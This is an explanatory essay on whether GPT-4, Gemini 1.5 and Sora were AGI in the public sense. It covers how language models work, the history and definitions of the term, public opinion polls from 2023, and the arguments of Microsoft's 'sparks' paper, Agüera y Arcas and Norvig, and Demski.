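# Were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Sora already AGI in the public sense of the word?

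## The models, and the claim that AGI had arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is general where earlier AI was narrow. People disagree about how general such a system must be and how well it must do each thing. The dispute sharpened in March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write essays, translate, produce computer code and pass a simulated bar exam. Later that year, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that the leading models already had the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford and a former director of research at Google. Critics replied within days that the two had lowered the standard for AGI. In February 2024, two more systems gave both sides new examples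 to cite. Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in several novels' worth of text at once, and OpenAI's Sora generated realistic video from a written description.

### Narrow and general AI

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of narrow AI. It played chess better than any human and could do nothing else. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is general by comparison. It can summarise a contract, translate a letter and find the bug in a spreadsheet formula without a separate system for each job.

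Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the term AGI to the late 1990s and early 2000s in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She says some researchers felt that projects like Deep Blue had drawn their colleagues away from the original aim of building broadly capable, humanlike machines, and they adopted "AGI" as a name for that aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a put-down for everyone with more limited goals.

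A system can be more general than Deep Blue and still fall well short of a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for any model that can perform a variety of tasks, and "AGI" for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. GPT-4 was plainly general-purpose AI. Much of the argument is about how much more a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

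### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text.

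Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is". The network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training program then compares these predictions with the actual continuation and shifts the weights slightly to make that continuation more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right answer, so the penalty is almost zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Over weeks or months, the network learns grammar, facts, the layout of a proof and the conventions of programming languages, since all of them help with prediction. To write something, the finished model picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

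The model predicts tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English.

A model that has only been pre-trained is awkward to use, because it may answer a question or may continue with more questions, as many documents on the internet do. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, and its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and further training rewards the kinds they prefer. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-4*, attributes its abilities mainly to pre-training and credits human feedback with steering them. The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit that account, since the model did about equally well on average on multiple-choice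 questions with and without this tuning. ChatGPT's helpful manner therefore came largely from the tuning, while most of its knowledge came from predicting text.

A model's context window is the amount of material, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. The user's request, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the reply so far all have to fit inside it. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) notes that a chatbot could "forget" something after a few turns, and one reason is that anything outside the window has no influence on the answer.

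In-context learning also happens in the context window, and the case for calling these models general would have been much weaker without it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, popularized the term. Until then, getting good results on a new language task usually meant retraining a model on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. They might give GPT-3 some English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence alone, and the model would supply the French. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into a window of 2,048 tokens, and sometimes gave only an instruction in plain English.

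It is debatable how much of this is learning. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model acquires a new skill on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. The effect also ends once the examples leave the context window, because the model itself has not changed. People keep what they learn on one job and build on it in the next, an ability that AI researchers call continual learning. GPT-4 lacked this ability, and in the announcement OpenAI listed among the model's limitations that it "does not learn from its experience".

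Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A frequently cited one is MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but a model's score can be inflated if its training text included the questions or similar ones. Tests designed for people have a further problem, Mitchell told Scientific American, because a machine cannot necessarily do what a human with the same score could do.

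### GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sora

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It accepted text and images and produced text, though at first the public could enter only text. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, got immediate access with a usage cap, while software developers joined a waiting list. The standard context window was 8,192 tokens, around 6,000 words, and a limited group got a version with four times as much. Most of the training data ended in September 2021. OpenAI described the model as performing at human level on various professional and academic tests and, in the same sentence, as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The company kept the model's size and training details secret. GPT-4 stayed in ChatGPT until 30 April 2025, the retirement date given in *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

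Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. It took in text, images, audio, video and computer code, and answered in text. Its distinguishing feature was its context window. Previous Gemini models had 32,000 tokens; Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, gave the new figure as 128,000 in the standard version and up to one million in a private preview for selected developers and businesses. A million tokens can hold an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or more than 700,000 words, which Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, equated to around seven novels. On 9 April, Konzelmann and Li (2024) announced that Google was opening the model to developers in more than 180 countries. On 14 May, Hsiao (2024), in *Get more done with Gemini*, announced that Google was extending it, with the million-token window, to paying users of its chatbot.

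OpenAI announced Sora on the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5. Sora could generate a video up to a minute long from a written description, animate a still image, or extend an existing clip. It is a diffusion model, which starts from something like television static and removes the noise in many small steps until a video remains. Sora could not hold a conversation or answer a question, so by itself it was a weak candidate for AGI. It entered the debate because its videos might be evidence of a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets a system predict what happens next. OpenAI's *Sora* described the system as a foundation for models that "understand and simulate the real world", and called that capability an important milestone on the way to AGI. It also acknowledged that a person in a Sora video might bite into a cookie and leave no bite mark.

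For most of 2024 the public knew Sora only through clips that other people had chosen to show. OpenAI first gave access to some artists and film-makers and to "red teamers", specialists who probe a system for possible harms. On 9 December 2024 it released a faster version, limited to 20-second videos, to paying ChatGPT users outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (*Sora is here*, 2024). OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026.

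Systems of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these three. OpenAI now directs developers to its GPT-6 generation and is shutting down even GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. GPT-4 had placed no higher than the 12th percentile on the AMC 10, a much easier contest for American school students.

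### A question of words and a question of fact

Whether GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Sora were AGI in the public sense of the word depends on what people outside the field understood by "AGI" and on what these systems could do. People can easily mistake a disagreement about the word's meaning for one about the systems' abilities.

Two people can agree that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and that it sometimes made things up, yet disagree about whether it was AGI. Someone who takes AGI to mean a system that can attempt almost any kind of mental task will say that it was, while someone who takes it to mean a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter, will say that it wasn't. More experiments wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what AGI means.

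People also disagree about facts. Two people might both define AGI as matching a typical adult at most mental work, but differ over whether a bar exam score is good evidence that a model does so. More testing helps here, especially on unfamiliar problems.

The public's meaning of "AGI" matters because specialists have never agreed on a definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also made their claim in *Noema*, a magazine for general readers, who could only understand the word in whatever sense they already gave it. The relevant meaning is the one the public had before the models appeared, since anyone who sets a standard after seeing what a system can do may raise or lower it.

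In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether the models of the day were AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that, despite their flaws, these models would be seen in a few decades as the first true examples of AGI. Researchers at Microsoft claimed only "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected the claim that AGI had arrived and likened it to breathless predictions going back to the 1960s. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, treated AGI as a matter of degree and placed ChatGPT and Gemini in the lowest grade, "emerging". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people.

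The same dispute has since resumed over newer systems. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes a *Nature* comment in which four of the university's academics say that AGI has arrived. Marcus introduces a reply that he wrote with two colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that such claims mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

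## What the public took AGI to mean

### From a paper on arms races to a book title

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, worried that machines able to copy themselves and build weapons molecule by molecule would set off a new arms race, and he thought that advanced AI might do the same even without them. The paper defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The machine had to be able to replace a human brain in such tasks, but it did not have to be conscious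 or work like a brain.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, had been using it for a few years before he learned of Gubrud's paper. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. He had reasons to avoid "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for much the same thing. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting name for a program like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has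 a mind really has one.

At first the term AGI described an aim more than an achievement. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, used it for research that tried to engineer general intelligence in the short term, which they thought ordinary AI research did not do. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits that book with popularizing the term, in contrast to what Goertzel called "narrow AI". In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said that one of his main goals had been to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He and the futurist Bruce Klein held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which convinced him that many AI researchers had kept quiet about wanting to build general intelligence in order to protect their reputations. A yearly conference, which he kept open to every approach,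 followed from 2008.

A research community can work toward a goal without saying exactly what would count as reaching it. Goertzel himself thought the word "general" was a problem, because every real intelligence has limits and is better at some kinds of problem than others. If he is right, requiring complete generality would rule out people too.

### What people found when they looked it up

Someone who looked up the term before GPT-4 would probably have read Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*. In July 2022 the article defined AGI as an agent's ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can", and narrow AI as any program "designed to solve exactly one problem".

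Those definitions leave a very large gap, and by 2022 some systems were already in it. Citing an article in the technology outlet VentureBeat, Wikipedia's editors reported a consensus that GPT-3 was not AGI, although some people thought it too advanced to count as narrow. They also described Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform more than 600 tasks, as "general-purpose", but did not suggest that it was AGI. So before GPT-4 came out, Wikipedia's editors did not treat the ability to do many different things as enough to make a system AGI. Both systems were much weaker than GPT-4, though, which may be partly why they were not considered AGI.

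Wikipedia's wording changed after GPT-4. By May 2024 its article described a debate over the definition of AGI and over whether models such as GPT-4 were early, incomplete forms of it. A later version, which Surf Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* reproduces, defines AGI as AI that would match or surpass people "across virtually all cognitive tasks". The change from "any" to "virtually all" makes the standard a little easier to meet. The later version also requires a system to do tasks as well as a person, rather than be able to learn them, which could make the standard easier or harder to meet, depending on the system.

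Other reference sites set a similar standard. TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes AGI as intended to perform "any task that a human being is capable of". Wiktionary's *artificial general intelligence* defines the term as AI that "matches or exceeds the intelligence and capabilities of human beings". The established dictionaries took longer to record the term. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2023) listed "AGI" on 13 November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, and Price's *Artificial General Intelligence, Shrinkflation and Snackable* (2024) reported that the full term was in the Oxford English Dictionary's June 2024 update. These dates suggest that the term was only just reaching general readers when the argument about GPT-4 began.

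Journalists usually have room to explain AGI in only a few words, and the standard varies with the words they pick. Scientific American gave "a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence" as the simplest version. The Wall Street Journal used "AI that is smarter than humans" in an April 2026 sentence that Dictionary.com's *AGI* entry quotes as an example of usage. A machine exactly as intelligent as a person would be AGI by Scientific American's definition but not by the Journal's. The Journal's sentence was also written three years too late to be evidence of what people understood in 2023.

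OpenAI published its own definition in its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. Scientific American quotes it: AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording is unusually specific, and nearly every word affects the result:

- "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to direct it step by step, however clever its answers are.
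- "Outperform" means that equalling a human worker is not enough.
- "Most" allows for failures, so a system could be hopeless at some jobs and still qualify.
- "Economically valuable work" leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. On a plain reading it includes plumbing and nursing, which a chatbot cannot do.

These definitions differ on whether physical work counts. Gubrud's machines had to run mines. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a generally intelligent machine would be able to grease a car. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This shift had at least begun before GPT-4. Wikipedia's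 2022 definition already covered only intellectual tasks, so nobody had to loosen it in 2023 to excuse GPT-4 from physical work. The same article did, however, list moving objects among the other important capabilities of an intelligent system.

### Four readings of the term

Most of these definitions fit one of four readings, which differ in how wide a range of tasks a system must cover, how well it must do them, and whom it must match.

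| Reading | What a system must do to be AGI | Wording close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Attempt almost any kind of mental task, including tasks outside its training | The contrast with narrow AI that Goertzel helped to spread |
| Ordinary-person | Do most mental tasks about as well as a typical adult | Wiktionary: "matches or exceeds" human intelligence and capabilities |
| Any-task | Do any task, or any mental task, that a human can do | Wikipedia in 2022: "any intellectual task that a human being can" |
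| Economic | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter |

Some of the wordings in the table fit more than one reading. Wiktionary's "human beings" could mean typical adults or the whole species at its best. TechTarget's entry first describes a system that could find a solution when "faced with an unfamiliar task", which is close to the generality reading, but then refers to "any task". Gubrud's definition combines the any-task and economic readings, since it requires a machine that could fill almost any role in industry or war.

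A system that attempted any written job and did most of them about as well as an average office worker would be AGI on the generality and ordinary-person readings, even if it could not conduct original research or argue an appeal and someone had to check its output. It would fail the any-task reading, because humans can do mental tasks that it couldn't, and the economic reading, because it would neither outperform people nor work autonomously. The readings can't be simply ranked from easy to hard, because an autonomous system that beat human workers at 80% of paid work but could not do the rest would pass the economic reading and fail the any-task one.

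The any-task reading is also ambiguous. "Any task that a human being can do" might mean everything that one particular person can do, or everything that at least one person somewhere can do. No human being could meet the stricter version, since no one person can perform heart surgery, prove new theorems and interpret between Finnish and Korean. Under Wikipedia's phrase "understand or learn", a system that cannot yet do a task could still qualify if it were able to learn it. But GPT-4 did not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next.

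### What Americans told the pollsters

Definitions show what people could have read about AGI, while three surveys from the spring and summer of 2023 asked American adults about it directly. All three came after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so they cannot clearly show what people thought before then.

The research company Public First surveyed 2,052 adults online between 8 and 19 March 2023, and GPT-4 came out midway through the survey. One question, paraphrased in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), was about when "a human level artificial general intelligence (AGI)" would arrive. In the report's summary, 28% believed it had already happened, but in the body the figure is 21%. The expected date of arrival also differs, from 2023–2029 in the summary to 2030–2039 in the body.

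Dupont and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, but they may have left the "don't knows" out of the higher figure. Their report also gives two figures for the share of people who thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a century, 19% and 26%, and the 26% covers only those "who expressed an opinion". If they did the same for AGI, 28% of people with an opinion could easily be 21% of everybody, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for all adults. Either way, at least a fifth of Americans appear to have thought that human-level AGI existed in March 2023, when only a third of them had used ChatGPT.

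Two weeks later, Morning Consult got a far higher number. Its *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) surveyed 2,203 adults online from 3 to 6 April, with a margin of error of two percentage points. The pollsters first asked how much people had seen, read or heard about AGI, which they explained as a machine's ability "to perform any tasks that a human is capable of" and as "a more advanced form of artificial intelligence". Fifty-nine per cent said a lot (18%) or some (41%), 22% said not much, and 18% said nothing at all.

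A later question in the survey was "do you believe existing AI tools are capable of the following?", and one of the items was "achieving artificial general intelligence". Twenty-one per cent of adults answered "yes, definitely" and 49% "yes, probably", a total of 70%. The total was 83% among people who used AI at least weekly and 66% among those who had not used it at all in the past month.

That does not mean that 70% of Americans thought GPT-4 was AGI, because "capable of achieving" is ambiguous. A teacher can call a student capable of becoming a doctor without thinking that the student is one. Morning Consult's own write-up, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, uses "could achieve" in a heading. Before asking the question, Morning Consult also told people that some technology companies had claimed signs of AGI in their products and that well-known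 figures such as Elon Musk wanted a pause in AI development. The published answers include no "don't know", so even people who had never heard of AGI seem to have had to choose a side.

Morning Consult next asked whether existing tools could achieve "AI singularity", which it had earlier explained as the point where AGI exceeds human intelligence, and 61% said yes. This makes it still harder to take the 70% literally. It seems more likely that many respondents were agreeing with an alarming but vague idea from the news than that six in ten adults thought the chatbots of April 2023 could surpass humanity. Respondents who applied the earlier question's definition, "any tasks that a human is capable of", would have had to count physical tasks such as cooking dinner and changing a tyre.

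Morning Consult also used more than one definition. Its questionnaire referred to "any tasks", not just mental ones, while its article used almost exactly Wikipedia's phrase about understanding or learning any intellectual task. Readers of the article would think respondents had been asked about a less capable machine than they actually were.

### Two years to AGI, five to human-level AI

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey did not define AGI for respondents, so it is a better guide to how people understood the word on their own. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report a supplementary wave of 1,099 US adults, conducted from May to July 2023. They asked, "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that...?" Respondents could enter a number, say that the thing already existed, or say that it never would.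 Among those who did not answer "never", the median was two years for the first AGI and five years for both the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence.

In that wave, Anthis and colleagues defined only "robots/AIs" and "large language models". They left other terms undefined to keep the questionnaire manageable and to limit the influence of their own wording.

The median forecasts put AGI before human-level AI, which is odd under most published definitions because they require AGI to match human beings. One explanation is that many respondents took AGI to mean something less than human-level, such as a broadly useful assistant, which would be close to the generality reading. The questionnaire may have encouraged this, because it also had an item about banning artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans", which suggests that AGI could be no smarter than humans.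 Respondents who had never seen the term might equally have guessed from its three familiar words that it meant "AI in general", which already existed.

The figures do not prove that people thought AGI was easier than human-level AI, though, because each median leaves out anyone who answered "never" to that question. Suppose five people expect human-level AI in 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, which gives a median of 5. For AGI, the first three give the same dates and the other two say "never", so the median of the remaining answers, 1, 2 and 5, is 2. These are the medians that Anthis and colleagues found, yet nobody in the example gave AGI an earlier date, and two people thought it was harder. Probably few real people answered this way, but we cannot rule it out from the medians alone.

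Answers also depended heavily on the options offered. In the main AIMS wave of 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked in how many years AI would be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. There was no "not sure" option, and 10% said "never". When they asked whether AI could ever be sentient and allowed "not sure", 24% said it could not and 38% were not sure. The AGI question had the same format as the first question, with no "not sure" option, so its two-year median probably includes many people who had no real view. The identical five-year medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are consistent with this, since researchers distinguish sharply between the two and five is a convenient number to guess.

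### Which reading fits the answers

Polls from March and April 2023 suggest that Americans did not share a settled idea of AGI. Public First asked when AGI would arrive and found that 21% or 28% thought it already had. Morning Consult asked a yes-or-no question, after a preamble about companies' claims, and 70% said yes. The wording probably explains most of the difference, though news about GPT-4 may explain some. Many respondents also knew little about what AI could do. Only 54% of Public First's sample believed that AI could play chess at a human level, though Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov a quarter of a century earlier.

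Public First asked people what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human. The most common answer was to hold a conversation with a human (47%), followed by being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%), while 12% thought an AI could never be as smart as a human. GPT-4 could plainly hold a conversation, but discovering a new scientific idea was much harder. When asked which animal was closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI of the day, 29% chose a human adult, more than chose any other animal.

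For a later Pew Research Center report, *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 to say in their own words what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot. Eight per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models. Respondents were asked about AI, not AGI, and answers from 2026 cannot show what people thought in 2023. But the answers suggest why "general" might mean little to someone outside the field. When Goertzel took up the term, the best-known AI was a chess program, and "general" marked an obvious difference from it. AI already seems general to someone who thinks of it as a chatbot that will discuss recipes,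 tax law and heartbreak in one sitting.

The polls support the ordinary-person reading best, though only weakly. The reference works tied AGI to human ability, and Public First's respondents judged human ability by things people recognise in one another, such as conversation and creativity. Hardly any of the answers suggest that people compared machines with a complete list of human tasks, as the any-task reading requires. The AIMS medians give the generality reading some support, but confusion about an undefined term could also have produced them. The polls give almost no support to the economic reading, since none of the three 2023 surveys asked the public about OpenAI's definition.

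Before GPT-4, someone who looked up AGI was most likely to find the any-task definition. Morning Consult's pollsters also used a version of it to explain AGI to respondents. A person who had looked the term up therefore had good reason to expect a machine that could do anything a person can, even if most people who answered the polls had something looser in mind.

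## The case that general competence already made them AGI

The best-known arguments that GPT-4 was AGI rely on its breadth, and none requires it to do everything a person can. GPT-4 could attempt nearly any mental task that a user could put into words, often with some success, even when nobody had trained it for that task. Researchers at Microsoft called it only an incomplete AGI, while an AI safety researcher argued in March 2024 that such models were also human-level. Four academics made a similar case for newer models in *Nature* in February 2026.

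### Microsoft's "sparks"

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft experimented with an early version of GPT-4 before its public release. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 researchers. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

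The researchers did not know what text OpenAI had used in training, and it might have included the answers to standard benchmarks, so they made up their own tasks instead. In one, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for the diagrams in scientific papers. Their version of the model handled only text, so it had to work out where the shapes should go without seeing them. The drawing was crude but recognisable. To check that the model had not copied existing code, they deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and it put the horn on the head.

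In another test, researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, to spread the weight, and resting the laptop on top.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded only that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They reported that it made arithmetic mistakes, invented facts and struggled with tasks that needed planning ahead, such as writing a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first. It also fell short of their own definition of AGI because it did not learn from experience. They recognised that AGI is commonly defined as the ability to do anything a human can do, and said they were not claiming that GPT-4 came close to this. Someone who held that definition could therefore accept all of their results and still deny that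 GPT-4 was AGI.

Critics objected that outsiders could not rerun the tests. The version OpenAI released was not the one that the Microsoft team had used, and since OpenAI kept the training data secret, nobody could check whether the tasks were really new to the model. Bubeck and colleagues themselves called their approach subjective and informal. The objection is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single example. It weakens the broad finding less, because anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription could soon test GPT-4 on odd tasks of their own.

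Anyone who infers "general intelligence" from a set of striking examples also has to assume that success on some unfamiliar tasks predicts success on others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. They have argued for about a century over whether *g* is a real capacity or just a statistical summary of many separate skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares the disagreement over the Microsoft team's claim with that older dispute. The assumption is riskier for a language model than for a person. GPT-4 could write code for a picture it couldn't see but made mistakes on short sums, which would be a strange combination in a person.

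### From a fixed list of tasks to an open one

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim and ran no tests. Their examples were ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude, so the claim also covered models weaker than GPT-4. They held that these models were already general in five ways:

- Topics: the models could discuss anything that people had written about online.
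- Tasks: they could answer questions, summarise, translate, explain, tell stories and do customer support, among other things.
- Modalities, or kinds of input and output: the most popular ones handled text and images, and some systems added audio, video or a robot's sensors.
- Languages: they could converse in dozens, and translate between pairs of languages for which the training data held no translations.
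- Instructability: they could pick up a new task from the prompt, through in-context learning.

Instructability matters most to the argument. Engineers could in principle cover many topics, tasks and languages by combining enough narrow systems, but they could not get in-context learning that way, because they would have to foresee every task a user might think up. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". A user can define the word in one sentence and ask for more examples. In their view, a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if its engineers chose the tasks. By that standard, DeepMind's many-task system Gato was narrow AI.

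The argument can't rest on in-context learning alone, because GPT-3 could already do it and, according to Wikipedia, the consensus was that GPT-3 was not AGI. So the models must also be good enough at the new tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that the leading models "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and whose results can be scored. They don't say how good a model must be to count as competent, but the bar has to be below professional standard, since they accept that models which pass law and medical exams are not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors. The scoring condition also leaves out much of mental life, such as comforting a friend or deciding whether a novel is any good.

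Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defend this modest standard by comparing the models to the ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It was slow, unreliable and hard to use. But it could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops, and do different things under different conditions, so it could handle a wider range of tasks than earlier calculating machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Later computers were better in every respect, but they were not general in any further sense. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

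The comparison with ENIAC shows that a machine can be general and still perform poorly. It is less convincing as evidence that language models had reached a similar milestone, because generality has an exact meaning in computing. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. In that sense, ENIAC was roughly a modern computer with less speed and memory. No one has proved anything similar about in-context learning, and running GPT-4 for longer would not have turned it into a 2026 model. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued that Turing had a clear idea of universal computation, but that it is far from obvious he would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

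Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's most important premise for the public sense of AGI is that the leading models have significant general intelligence by "the everyday meanings of those two words". They have a point about "general", which in ordinary English rarely means "universal". A general practitioner, for example, treats most complaints and sends the rest to specialists. But set phrases often mean more than their parts. "Personal computer" doesn't mean any computer that belongs to a person, and people who learned "artificial general intelligence" from Wikipedia or Morning Consult's questionnaire learned a definition that required the ability to do any task. The appeal to everyday meanings works better for people who had never seen the term explained. Many of the AIMS respondents, for example, may have been guessing from the words alone.

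There is also some tension in the essay over whether AGI has a threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that general intelligence calls for a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or no, and that better measurement shows it to be continuous. Their evidence comes from arithmetic tests. If a test has only five-digit sums and gives no partial credit, small models get everything wrong and larger ones suddenly get most of it right. If the test includes easier sums and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise gradually. Yet they also say that there is a real break between narrow and general systems. Both views can hold if the range of tasks changes suddenly, from a fixed list to an open one, while skill improves gradually. But in-context learning may have improved gradually too, in which case the date of the "first AGI" depends partly on where someone draws the line.

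Agüera y Arcas and Norvig then give four explanations for why most commentators would not call the models AGI. One is a healthy scepticism about tests, which they largely share. They warn that developers often tune models to the exact kind of question in an exam, and that people tend to credit fluent speakers with intelligence. Another is loyalty to rival theories, especially the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by logical rules. They consider it useful to predict that neural networks will never pass a given test, because a network can refute the prediction by passing. But if a critic says that a system must be built in a particular way to count, whatever it can do, they think the critic has only shown that the test needs improving.

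Their other explanations are the wish to keep something special for humans, or for living things, and anxiety about who will gain and lose from AGI. In response to the first, they say that consciousness does not belong in the definition, because nobody knows how to measure it and measuring it would not change how well a system does any task. In response to the second, they ask people to separate what AGI should be from whether it exists.

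Some critics probably did have these motives, but they could still be right. The four explanations also omit a simpler one, which is that a person may deny GPT-4 was AGI because they take "AGI" to mean something more demanding. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised this objection in their reply, when they accused the essay of lowering the bar. The essay makes a strong case if "AGI" means general competence, but it does much less to persuade anyone who starts from another reading.

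### As good as a random human

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction often ask one another how long it will be until AGI. In *Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been answering "zero" for about a year. A transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-4 and its rivals. Demski thinks the people asking really want to know when AI will become catastrophically dangerous, and that they have no right to use "AGI" for that because the term belongs to the researchers who adopted it in the early 2000s.

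Demski studied computer science in that decade and remembers professors who responded to any mention of intelligence by asking "intelligence for what task?". It was respectable to build a program that played chess or found tumours in scans, but not to pursue intelligence in general. He thinks this was a reaction to the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field's grand ambitions had lost credibility. AGI was the fringe movement that kept those ambitions and defined itself against narrow AI. GPT-4 and similar models are not narrow. Demski argues that they will probably show "at least middling competence" on a task that wasn't in their training, and he considers this sufficient proof of generality.

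Demski is right about the contrast with narrow AI, but the early AGI researchers wanted more than systems that weren't narrow. Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin all had human-level ability or better in mind. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson argued for educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. GPT-4 was a long way from that. AGI had to be general rather than narrow from the beginning, but it is much less clear that any of the early researchers thought this was sufficient.

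Demski's second argument does not depend on the history. In an online discussion, he claimed that GPT-4 does at least as well as a random human on most tasks that can be described and completed entirely in text, even when the human speaks the right language. He believes that most people who list GPT-4's weaknesses are comparing it with experts. GPT-4 could not write a coherent series of novels or run a large engineering project, but neither could most people. His post describes a man who asked GPT-4 how to make as much money as possible from $100. Two months later, the man had a website with one comment and no sales, and a critic concluded that generative AI is bad at business. Demski admits that he went looking for a weak example, but it does show the pattern he means, since an average person's advice would hardly have made the man rich either.

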